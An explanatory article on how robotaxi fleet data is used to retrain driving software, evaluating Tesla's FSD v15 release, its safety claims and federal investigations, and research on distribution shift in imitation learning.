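# Retraining driving software on robotaxi pilot data, and the risks of releasing the result widely

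## How driving software is retrained from a working fleet

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Companies start with a pilot, a commercial service with limits on the number of cars, the area, the hours or the kinds of road. Engineers use recordings made by the cars to retrain the driving software, then install the new version on more cars, in more places, and sometimes on privately owned cars. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the longest public record of this work. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026.

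### Driverless and supervised cars

A robotaxi's automated driving system is the software and hardware that do all the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the places, roads, hours, speeds and weather in which the system is approved to drive. If the car gets stuck, a person elsewhere may send it guidance (remote assistance) but does not steer.

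In a private car with a supervised system, by contrast, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is one example. Version 15 began reaching American customers in November 2026 and still needs a driver watching at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

The same network can drive both robotaxis and customers' cars. On an earnings call reported in techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said that Tesla's robotaxis all run the same software and that customers would soon get it as version 15. He added that even with that software, customer cars would have to be added to Tesla's geofences (boundaries drawn on a map) and its fleet management before any of them could run without a driver.

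Elluswamy's statement supports the claim that two fleets run the same software. It is not evidence that the software has learned from the pilot's recordings or that the pilot has shown it drives safely, though the three claims are easily confused.

The role also changes what the recordings contain. In a supervised car, the human often takes over before a mistake has played out, so the log doesn't show what the software would have done next. It does record what the person thought was the right correction, which is useful for training. With no driver to take over, a driverless car keeps acting on its software's decisions, and the log records the results. Waymo argues that this exposes situations "that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". The company has a commercial reason to say this because it competes with firms that are developing driverless cars from driver-assistance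 systems, but the mechanism is plausible.

### One event through the cycle

In one hypothetical case, a driverless car is passing a parked delivery van when a child steps out from behind the van. The car stops in time, but it brakes much later than a careful driver would have. Nobody is hurt, and the ride continues.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a compact notation for what can happen next. The survey's worked example is a fleet of robots that open drawers, but the steps fit what driving companies describe. With some superscripts dropped, one turn of the cycle is:

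Bₖ = Collect(πₖ, Aₖ)

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ Curate(Bₖ)

(π̃, Wₖ₊₁) = TrainAndCalibrate(Dₖ₊₁, Wₖ)

πₖ₊₁ = Accept(π̃, πₖ; E)

The subscript k counts the turns. In the first line, π is the policy, which converts what a machine senses into what it does, and πₖ is the release now driving the cars. A is the collection plan, which sets what the cars should keep, and B is the resulting batch of recordings.

A fleet needs a plan for choosing recordings because most driving is routine. Sorting them only after the drive requires too much storage and labelling, according to *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), which proposes filtering on board the car. Rivian, an American electric carmaker, already has a recorder that uploads only "important, interesting events", according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The drawer robots upload every operator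 takeover and every pull with unusual forces, plus a small sample of ordinary successes. For a car, a sudden hard stop would be a natural trigger, so the incident at the van would be uploaded.

The company then sorts the data further. Waymo uses a model it calls the Critic to review driving logs and flag poor behaviour. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a public Waymo dataset, gives an idea of how much driving such sorting keeps. An automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of logs, using hand-written rules and AI models that interpret images and text, kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out roughly 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original driving. Waymo's internal thresholds may well differ from those for a research dataset.

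*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for deciding which events are worth keeping. In simplified symbols, it is V = w₁R + w₂U + w₃N, where R is how dangerous the scene is, U is the current model's uncertainty about it, N is how far it lies from the existing training data, and the three w's are weights. The scene with the child at the van scores high on R. Its total will fall in later rounds if the model learns to handle such scenes, because U and N will shrink.

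The second line of the notation adds the event to D, the accumulated training data (the sign ∪ means "combined with"). Curate covers quality checks and, in driving, must also cover labelling. A person or a model must mark the van and the child in the images and supply the behaviour that the car should have shown. People label accurately but slowly. Automatic labelling by other models is cheap but introduces noise and misalignment, so Xu, Cui and colleagues suggest reserving human effort for the rare and dangerous scenes. In the Waymo dataset, experts looked at critical moments and scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company generates an improved alternative to its own cars' flagged behaviour and trains on that. In the invented case, the alternative would be a path on which the car slows before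 it reaches the van.

TrainAndCalibrate then uses the same batch of recordings to produce a candidate policy π̃, which is the old network with changed parameters, and an updated simulator W. At Waymo the trained network is too large to run in a car, so engineers distil it by training a smaller "student" network to reproduce the behaviour of the large "teacher".

In the Accept step, the candidate replaces πₖ only if it drives better than πₖ on E, a set of test situations that neither the policy nor the simulator has trained on. In Waymo's published version of this step, the simulator tests the change and the Critic checks the fix, and the company must then confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. After that, the release goes to the cars, often to a few before the rest. A car with the new software should slow down beside a van even if it has never encountered a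 child behind one.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

One of the two main ways to change a network's driving through retraining is imitation learning, in which engineers record an expert driver and train the network to predict the expert's actions from the sensor data. The method is simple and needs no trial and error. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) (CARLA is a driving simulator) describes its weakness, which is that training measures errors only in situations the expert encountered. On the road, the network's own small errors put the car in other situations. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the network may have had no example of how to steer back, because the expert never drifted, and the errors compound. A low error on recordings is therefore necessary for good driving but not sufficient.

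One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner has reached. Human interventions in a supervised fleet provide something close to this as a by-product of normal operation, since each one corrects the car in a situation the software led it into. Even so, Xu and colleagues treat imitation in the training survey as a way to start a driving policy, and doubt that it can keep the car safe over longer stretches or in rare events.

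In reinforcement learning, the network drives, receives a score for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic law, and shifts towards behaviour that scores better. It may need millions of attempts, many of them ending in crashes, so it practises in simulation. Waymo calls this its inner learning loop. The flagged event described above goes through the outer loop. The score creates its own risk because it combines several aims into one number, and training can raise that number without serving all of them.

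The simulated traffic also has to respond to the software. If engineers simply replay the recorded scene at the van, the network may brake early, but the cyclist behind the car will still move exactly as recorded, even if that means passing through the car. According to *DRARL* (2025), a policy trained on such replays can overfit to one particular sequence of movements and become more dangerous. In closed-loop simulation, behaviour models control the surrounding traffic, so it reacts to what the software does. What the network learns then depends on how realistic those models are.

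The two methods usually go together: imitation for a competent start, reinforcement learning to refine it.

### One network or several parts

An older design splits driving into modules. Perception detects a child, prediction estimates where the child will go, and planning chooses a path. If the car brakes late, engineers can check each module's output to see which one failed. But errors accumulate from one module to the next, and the planner can use only the information that perception passes on. An end-to-end design replaces the modules with a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands, and training adjusts the whole network to drive better.

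Many current systems fall somewhere in between. Tesla describes FSD as an end-to-end network. Waymo has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones and lets training signals pass through the entire model, but it keeps explicit outputs, such as objects and road layout, that other software can check. A separate layer in the car can also block a planned path that breaks a physical limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo says that single end-to-end systems add risk because even the best AI models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot start over after an error. This argument is based on design, and neither of Waymo's posts compares its system with an end-to-end rival under comparable conditions.

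How far the effects of retraining spread depends partly on whether the driving software is built as separate modules or as a single network. Engineers can retrain one module and test it alone, although the modules after it will then receive different inputs. In a single network, the parameters that control braking beside vans may also control many other behaviors, so retraining to change the braking could change those too.

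### Why companies retrain from a fleet

If only 0.03% of miles contain something rare, a company needs a great many miles, which a fleet can supply, to collect a varied set of such events, and nobody can list in advance everything that will happen on a street. A fleet can also share what it learns from one car's close call with every other car, while a human driver's close call teaches only that driver. Waymo (2023) was already presenting the ability to learn from events across all its cars as an advantage of its software. Fleets can also teach software things unrelated to danger. Tesla's notes for version 15, as reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list a navigation model that learned from the routes the fleet's drivers prefer.

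Waymo's two posts give no figure for how much a round of fleet learning improves the driving. The clearest measurement comes from robot arms. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that pooled attempts at five handling tasks from up to 96 robots, trained one shared policy on the successful attempts, and used the failures to decide which successes to emphasize. On phone packaging, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% across 120 trials on robots that had supplied no training data. Larger fleets generally did better. But people labelled every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table afterwards, and both steps are harder to do in traffic.

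More miles of the same kind may add little. *Physical AI* cites a robot study in which extra demonstrations in surroundings already covered by the training data eventually stopped helping, while demonstrations with new surroundings and objects continued to help. If driving behaves similarly, software trained on a pilot in one district will improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and data from a new city will improve it more than another year of data from the old one.

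### Three open questions

The retraining cycle can select only from situations the cars have met, and a pilot's operational design domain limits what they meet. The simulator is calibrated on the same recordings, so it may have the same gaps. Developers can fill a gap with constructed scenes, but only if someone has thought of it. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, had to build a scene much like the one at the van. They reconstructed 140 real street scenes in 3D and inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who emerges from behind it. After five rounds of training on such scenes, with more examples each time where the model still failed, one driving model's collision-free rate rose from 0.390 to 0.765.

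Repeatedly retraining a network on its failures risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which it loses skills it had, according to *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026). Luo and colleagues guarded against this by mixing original driving data into every round, but still found that learning one skill can interfere with another. The same model halted before the line in 66.7% of cases when trained only to stop at stop signs, but in 35.8% when it had first learned the pedestrian task.

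When Luo and colleagues removed the paired control scenes, which had the parked vehicle but no pedestrian, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944, but only because the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. A test that counted only collisions would have ranked this version best. On a full-size car, the properly trained model got through safely in four of five runs, against one of five before training, which is encouraging but a very small sample. Tests also become less reliable with reuse. Each time a company uses the same set E to decide which candidate to keep, it fits the software a little more closely to E, so *Physical AI* recommends refreshing the set from time to time and holding back a final one for reporting. Waymo itself warns that without a good Critic the software risks "grading its own homework", but its driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from one underlying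 model and could in principle miss the same problems.

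## Tesla: from a small robotaxi service to software for private cars

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla opened its robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a few cars that it owned and ran itself. The company chose the first riders. Some cars carried a human safety monitor, and other staff watched remotely. In November 2026, Tesla began sending private owners version 15 (v15) of FSD (Supervised), which Tesla says is the software that drives the robotaxis.

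### From Austin to version 15

In July 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, forecast that Tesla's robotaxi service would reach about half the American population by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026). He also told investors that owners could "confidently" add their own cars to the network in 2026. In October 2026 the service still covered only parts of Texas and Florida, according to Sözcü's *Tesla araçlar taksi olacak*. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of AI software, had by then moved the date for customers' cars to "somewhere around Q2 next year".

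Version 14 reached customers in October 2025. On that month's earnings call, Tesla already said the robotaxi and customer versions had broadly the same architecture, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. That is a weaker claim than the one Tesla makes for v15, because two networks can share an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and still have different parameters and drive differently.

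Driverless service grew during 2026. On 3 September Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and it added Dallas in November. Teslarati reports that robotaxis based on the Model Y, an ordinary Tesla, now run 24 hours a day in eight cities. The service may not be fully driverless in all eight, since Sözcü found in October that some cars still carried attendants.

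Tesla announced v15 on 21 November. The first cars received v15.0.1, and volunteer trackers of Tesla updates initially found it only on American Model Ys with the AI4 computer. Musk promised a wide release for December. On 29 November, *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) still mentioned only first customers, so most subscribers were probably still driving with v14. Cars with the older HW3 computer run a cut-down v14, and Tesla has not said whether they will get v15.

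### What Tesla passes to private cars

Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Elluswamy's promise to give customers the robotaxis' software covered both the Model Y and the Cybercab. techAU adds that v15 had been running in the robotaxis for months with the old screen display. If so, the pilot served as a first stage of the rollout.

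The release notes describe only part of the training. Tesla attributes the main improvement to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a description the rest of the network can use. FSD, the robotaxis and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, share this encoder, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos. Such videos can teach a network what a loose dog or a flooded street looks like without a Tesla encountering one, but they don't show how a Tesla should steer and brake in the same place, so that part of the training needs other data.

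So far, the navigation model trained on the fleet's routes guides only the start and end of a trip. Elluswamy promised on the October call that "the collective intelligence of all the cars" would go into Tesla's maps, according to Teslarati's *Tesla is building its own maps to fix Navigation issues*. Those cars could include robotaxis, but a robotaxi has no driver whose favourite route a model could learn, so the preference data presumably comes from private cars.

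Neither the release notes nor the press accounts of the October call show that Tesla trained v15 on recordings from the pilot. Tesla probably used them, because a driverless car's log contains mistakes that no human cut short, but this is a guess. There is better evidence that customers' drives helped to train the software before the robotaxis used it. In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation based partly on interviews with nine former data labellers, who had annotated driving video for training. They marked good and bad driving in clips from cars using FSD and passed problems to engineers. The robotaxis then ran v15 before customers got it.

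techAU infers from the software's months in the robotaxis that Tesla was confident enough in its safety to release it. Tesla may have been confident, but the release notes contain no results from those months, such as the number of crashes, stranded cars or calls for remote assistance.

### A few hundred robotaxis and 1.74 million subscriptions

When Tesla presented its third-quarter results on 21 October 2026, its robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles without supervision. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports this figure and an eightfold rise during the quarter. If the rise refers to the running total, the robotaxis drove about seven-eighths of those miles between July and September. The pilot data would then come largely from one summer in the American South and provide little evidence of how the software performs in snow, ice or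 early darkness.

Texas had authorised 362 Model Ys and 449 Cybercabs to run driverless. Tesla also had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions, up 67% from a year earlier, or more than 2,000 for each authorised car.

The two groups also drive in different conditions. In October Tesla was still planning to extend the robotaxi service to 24 hours a day, higher-speed roads and more kinds of weather, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). By late November the Model Y service was running 24 hours a day. Customers can already use FSD on a freeway at night in the rain, and in around 20 national markets with different signs and road markings. Elluswamy told investors that Tesla had "a clear path" to millions of vehicles, but said the main obstacles were still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

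Customers around the world have been driving with earlier releases for years, which is a good answer to the charge that Tesla is taking its software from a small pilot to the whole world. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a vendor's blog post relaying figures from Elluswamy, puts the supervised total at 12 billion miles, about 6,000 times the driverless total. A fleet of that size will have met most of the roads, climates and unusual junctions that v15 will face, so customers' driving matters far more than the pilot as a source of variety for training.

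This argument is weaker for driving without a supervisor. Over those 12 billion miles, a person was there to stop many of the worst mistakes. The software drove without that help on the pilot's two million miles, which come from the narrower set of streets. Tesla therefore has comparatively little data on unsupervised driving in varied conditions. Even for the pilot's streets, two million miles is a small sample for events as rare as serious crashes.

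### Hand preparation before the Austin launch

Four former employees told Reuters that before public displays such as the Austin launch, staff worked long hours to map routes and train the software on specific hazards. They said this was meant to make the technology look more capable than it was, and that Tesla could not possibly do the same work on a broad scale. But Musk had long claimed that Tesla's technology would rely on cameras and AI, without the laborious local mapping that competitors do, and so could spread quickly through software updates.

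Preparing a route is reasonable. Tesla's rivals do it openly, and few people would want a driverless taxi to start work on streets its developer had not studied. The problem arises when Tesla treats the pilot's results as evidence of how the software drives elsewhere. Suppose labellers collect hundreds of clips of one confusing junction in Austin, and engineers retrain the network on them. Every customer then receives the changed parameters with the release. The retraining may improve driving at similar junctions, or it may help little beyond that one place. Good results at the Austin junction would not show which, and a map made for the Austin routes would not help a customer in Ohio.

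The former staff also said FSD sometimes failed at basic tasks, such as pulling over for emergency vehicles, stopping for school buses and leaving motorcyclists enough space. Two employees described clips of cars failing to avoid construction zones, including one in which a Tesla nearly hit workers. An informal "trauma team" in Palo Alto reviewed near misses with pedestrians, some of which ended only when the driver took over at the last second. Seven of the former labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them.

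This testimony is serious but limited. Reuters did not see the videos. Labellers see only the clips managers assign them, and a company looking for things to fix will assign many failures, so their impressions are weak evidence of how often FSD fails. Managers also restricted access to the worst footage, which could bias the impressions in the other direction. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The accounts also predate v15, and the service has grown since then, so Tesla either needs less preparation per street than it did in 2025 or has found a way to do more of it. Outsiders can't tell which, and the difference matters to private owners.

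### The claim of a 25-fold improvement

Tesla has described the improvement it claims for v15 in three ways, and each suggests a different measurement. Its headline is "25x better handling of safety critical cases", which could be a score on a collection of difficult scenes. In the release notes, Tesla says the new encoder improves "the critical intervention rate by 25x", which could be a count of how often human drivers had to take over. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, Phil Duan, one of the company's self-driving leads, called the new version "25x safer than v14 across the fleet" in a post on X, which could be a comparison of crashes. Tesla has not defined a critical intervention, and Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company also gives no baseline.

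An example with invented numbers shows why the wording matters. Suppose Tesla's test scenes represent the kinds of event behind 60% of critical interventions on the road. Version 15 fails 25 times less often on those kinds and is no better on the other 40%. The overall intervention rate then falls to

0.4 + 0.6 / 25 = 0.424

of its old value, an improvement of about 2.4 times. The figure of 25 would be true of the test scenes and badly misleading about the road.

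The source of the data behind Duan's version of the claim is also unclear, because customers were only just receiving v15. The robotaxis had been running it, but a car with nobody in the driver's seat cannot produce a driver's intervention. The comparison must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps Tesla's test drivers or recorded scenes on which engineers ran both versions of the software. Duan added that the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and appears only over millions of miles. He is right about rare events in general, but this means that no individual owner can check the claim.

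Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the news site Electrek estimates a 25-fold gain would mean roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for v14. Elluswamy once set a much higher standard for driving without supervision, saying that the average distance between critical interventions should equal the distance between human collisions, about 700,000 miles (Electrek, 2025). The estimate for v15 is a fourteenth of that. The standard may be too strict, since many interventions prevent only an awkward moment rather than a crash. Still, Tesla already runs this software in cars without steering wheels, so the company must have much better internal figures or apply a different standard on the streets it has chosen.

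Tesla's earlier promises give some reason for caution. Tesla said that v13 would bring five to six times more miles between necessary interventions than v12.5. Electrek found an increase of about 2.7 times in drives that volunteers logged, from 183 miles to roughly 500, though the dataset covered only 15,000 miles. Electrek's *Musk says Tesla FSD v15 will 'far exceed' human safety* notes that Musk had made almost the same promise of superhuman safety for v12 and v14.

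The choice of baseline could also matter a great deal, because volunteers' results varied between v14 releases. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* charts the miles between critical disengagements, when a driver switches the system off to avoid danger. They peaked with v14.1 and dropped sharply in later v14 releases. The drop may reflect a regression, but Roth considers two other explanations. Only early-access users had v14.1, whereas v14.2 came with a free trial for a far larger group, who may drive in other places and take over more readily. The peak also rests on so few events that its margin of error is extremely wide. The share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed across v14, which makes a dramatic worsening less likely. A comparison of v15 with v14 could still produce very different multiples depending on which v14 release and which group of drivers Tesla used.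 V15 is now starting with early-access users as well.

### Tesla's crash figures and the objections to them

The case that FSD is already safe for customers rests mainly on crash rates. Over 12 months, Tesla counted 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against 660,164 for the average American driver. Tesla bases its claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human on these figures. It counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver took over during that time.

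Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review an earlier version of these statistics, and ten of them called the safety report misleading marketing. Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags opened with a federal count of all crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, which includes many milder ones. This error alone inflated the result by a factor of three. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, likened the comparison to boasting that "my jet airplane is faster than your World War II bomber", because Tesla's cars are much newer than the average American car.

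Koopman's objection still applies to the ninefold claim, which compares FSD with the average driver in an average car. It applies much less to another figure in the same Tesla report. Teslas that people drove themselves, with active safety features such as automatic braking switched on, went 2,031,221 miles per major collision. Compared with those cars, FSD's advantage is about threefold. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence on FSD (Supervised), compares the same two groups on each class of road and shows 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, an advantage of 1.7 to 3.2 times. Elluswamy put the advantage at two times in the post that Basenor relayed.

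An advantage of two to three times is believable and would be worth having. But nobody outside Tesla has audited the figure, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on, perhaps on easier trips or in better weather. The figure also measures the driver and the software together. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian the software missed, the mile still counts as a safe one with FSD. The more often drivers step in like this, the less useful the figure is as a measure of the software alone.

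For the software alone, The Next Web reports that the Austin robotaxis crashed about four times as often as the human average. That result should not carry much weight either, because it comes from a small fleet in one city and the comparison depends heavily on whether both figures include minor collisions. Still, it is a reminder that a good record under supervision does not show that the software will drive well unsupervised.

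### When a person supervises software built to drive alone

Tesla can argue that putting v15 in private cars is the cautious way to release it widely, because every customer stays behind the wheel. If the software makes a new mistake on a kind of road the robotaxis never used, the driver can correct it. This argument depends on how well people supervise software that almost never needs correcting.

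Electrek's estimate implies distances of 2,000 and 50,000 miles between critical interventions. At 2,000 miles, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year must prevent something dangerous every two months. At 50,000 miles, this happens about once in four years, and the driver has perhaps a second or two to notice. The improvement is real, but each trouble-free month gives the driver more reason to look away. If the chance of missing an error rose as fast as the number of errors fell, the extra reliability would bring no gain in safety. There is no evidence that attention falls that far, but the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, has cited over-reliance in urging EU states to take a precautionary approach to FSD.

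Version 15 loosens one of the protections against this by making the cabin camera's attention monitoring less strict in the faster driver profiles, which customers can choose. techAU calls this an odd choice for a system that still needs a human ready to take over. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would allow people to "text and drive, essentially" within a month or two, but six months later it had not done so.

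The change to the driver's display is harder to judge. The old screen drew the cars, lanes and objects that FSD had detected. Its replacement, Reality View, shows a realistic video generated by the driving network, with arrows for the car's planned turns. The arrows should make supervising easier by showing the driver what the car will do next. But the generated video can look complete even where the network has interpreted the street incorrectly. A missing cyclist may have been easier to spot among the old display's simple blocks and lines. Tests of how quickly drivers notice such omissions on each display would be useful.

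Robotaxis and private cars also differ in what they can do when the software is uncertain. A driverless taxi can stop and request remote assistance, and its company can change the boundaries of its operating area overnight. In a private car, the person in the driver's seat has to take over, at whatever speed the car is travelling. Engineers who tune software to manage without a driver may make it wait longer, or keep trying longer, than a supervising driver expects. A driver who is used to v14 handing over control in a certain place may find that v15 tries to continue.

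The customer release also contains features that the taxi service has little reason to use. Bike Rack Mode lets FSD drive with a rack on the back but prevents it from reversing. The car slows for speed cameras and remembers those where its owner has overruled it twice. It also uses the owner's history when choosing parking. Early owners have posted complaints, including two about cars that tried to park in disabled bays. These are small matters, but they show that even months of robotaxi use could not have tested everything in the release, although both fleets run the same code.

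### Federal investigations

Tesla's supervised systems were under federal investigation well before v15. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, after cars using it hit emergency vehicles. Two years later Tesla recalled the cars and installed software meant to detect and alert inattentive drivers.

By May 2026 NHTSA had four active investigations into FSD and Autopilot, according to Reuters. One concerned dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Another covered at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which the system failed in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility. The agency was also examining whether the 2023 software changes to Autopilot had done enough to keep drivers attentive, which bears directly on Tesla's defence of supervised release.

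All four investigations began before customers had v15, and the new network may have fixed the faults that NHTSA is studying, kept them or replaced them with others. In its release notes, Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather but gives no specifics about red lights, fog or glare. An open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect, and releasing a new version does not resolve the investigation.

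In September 2026 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, according to Anews' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026). The agency made 21 requests about how Tesla had certified the car, with answers due on 30 October after an extension, as 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华*. The investigation does not assess how well FSD drives.

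Its outcome could still affect private owners soon. Teslarati reports that Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use at $29,990, with first deliveries planned for December. Elluswamy's conditions for driverless customer cars, which are Tesla's geofences and fleet management, would presumably apply to these Cybercabs. But a Cybercab has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so Tesla could no longer rely on the owner to correct the software's driving.

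## Experiments on driving models outside their training conditions

When a company moves a release from its pilot to other roads, the network meets situations that differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. To define it, let s be a situation, meaning everything the car senses at one moment, and let ℓ(s, π) be the error that policy π makes in it. Training looks for parameters that keep the average error over the data small:

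Σ p_train(s) ℓ(s, π)

Here p_train(s) is the share of situation s in the training data. The average error that passengers experience instead weights each situation by p_use(s), its share of actual driving. Distribution shift means that the two shares differ. A low average error in training doesn't guarantee a low error in situations where p_train(s) is zero.

For a fleet, the shares have more structure:

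p_train(s) ∝ r(s) · p(s | πₖ, pilot area)

p_use(s) = p(s | πₖ₊₁, wider area)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the upright bar means "given". The area and the software release both change between the two lines. A new area brings new streets, weather and local habits. New software gets into new situations even on the old streets, because a car's steering and braking help determine what it meets next. The term r(s), which appears only in the first line, is the chance that the company records situation s and keeps it for training.

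Engineers can raise r(s) to collect more data on a rare situation, but this yields nothing if the pilot never encounters it. A fleet kept off hard roads collects no data on driving them, and Tesla's pilot probably recorded little driving in snow.

### Why small errors compound

Distribution shift affects imitation learning even on unchanged streets, because the network's own errors lead it away from the situations the expert encountered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the resulting harm. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If the network's action differs from the expert's at an average rate ε in situations from the expert's driving, its expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

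The square comes from a simple worst case, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches. If the error rate is the same at every step, the network makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is at most ε. If it is completely lost from then on, it pays 1 for each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all values of t gives

extra cost ≤ ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1) / 2

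If T = 100 and ε = 0.001, then at ten decisions a second the drive lasts ten seconds, with one error per thousand decisions. The bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, equivalent to ten wholly bad steps out of a hundred. If errors are spread evenly over the drive, the worst case is about 4.9. It reaches 10 if all the risk falls on the first step, where the chance of an error would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 and an error would make all 100 steps bad.

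Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a much lower bound for a network whose error rate is ε in the situations its own driving leads to. Let u be the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. To derive the bound, suppose the network drives the first part of the trip and the expert drives the rest, and the handover moves one step later at a time. Each move replaces one expert action with one of the network's, adding at most u if the two actions differ. They differ at an average rate of ε, so after T moves, when the network drives the whole trip, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.1.

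The drop from 10 to 0.1 depends on assumptions that may not hold in traffic. u stays near 1 only if the expert can recover from the network's mistakes within a few steps. A driver can steer back after drifting half a metre but cannot undo a collision, and if u is as large as T, the bound returns to 10. Without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid a worst-case error that grows with the square of T, even if the learner can consult the expert as it goes, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The network must also achieve the 0.001 error rate in situations its own driving creates, which is harder than achieving it on the expert's recordings.

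Both results are upper limits, and many systems will do better. But steering and braking are continuous quantities, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, not just with its square, even in a stable system. It also gives preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage prevent this.

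Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which repeatedly consults the expert about situations the learner has reached, in a cycle much like a fleet's. After each round of driving, engineers add the expert's answers to all the earlier data and train the next network on the whole collection. The guarantee needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and it covers the best network from all the rounds, which may not be the last. A company that always installs its newest network would have to check that it is the best.

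Recordings from a deployed system can therefore correct one kind of shift, because they contain the situations the software itself gets the car into, but they do not correct the other two. The bounds cover one fixed task, so an error rate measured in the pilot area no longer applies in a city with different streets and traffic. DAgger also collects an answer for every situation the network reached, whereas a fleet keeps only a small selection of events.

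### From one city to another

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how driving models perform in a city left out of their training data. They used NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark built from drives recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The model plans a path through a recorded scene, and the path is scored out of 100 on criteria such as staying on the road, keeping clear of other objects and making progress. The researchers trained two models without Pittsburgh data. Their scores fell by 10.8 and 10.6 points on Pittsburgh scenes, and by less than one point in the other three cities. A simple model that receives only the car's own motion lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the drop is unrelated to what the sensors detect around the car.

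The benchmark's usual split between training and test scenes hides much of this loss, because 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a new split with almost no overlap, trained models on each version, and compared them on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which were in either training set. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower under the new split. The best of them, DrivoR, fell only from 93.2 to 89.7, but the share of scenes in which it scored zero doubled, from 2.7% to 5.5%.

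Almost all of the difference arose at places that a training drive had passed. For one model, the gap was 6.9 points at such places and 0.7 elsewhere. The models had memorised streets, and two of them could draw roads hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible ones. This memory helps a robotaxi on its own routes, and some companies deliberately supply the same knowledge through maps. But good results on those routes overstate how well the model would drive on streets outside its training data.

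Löwens and colleagues, however, whose August 2026 study Poh and colleagues discuss, also removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR. Their benchmark includes artificial views from positions off the recorded path, where memorised streets may help less. The 11-point drops also concern two other models. The two findings may therefore be compatible, and neither shows how much memory matters to a real car, whose plan affects the situations it faces next.

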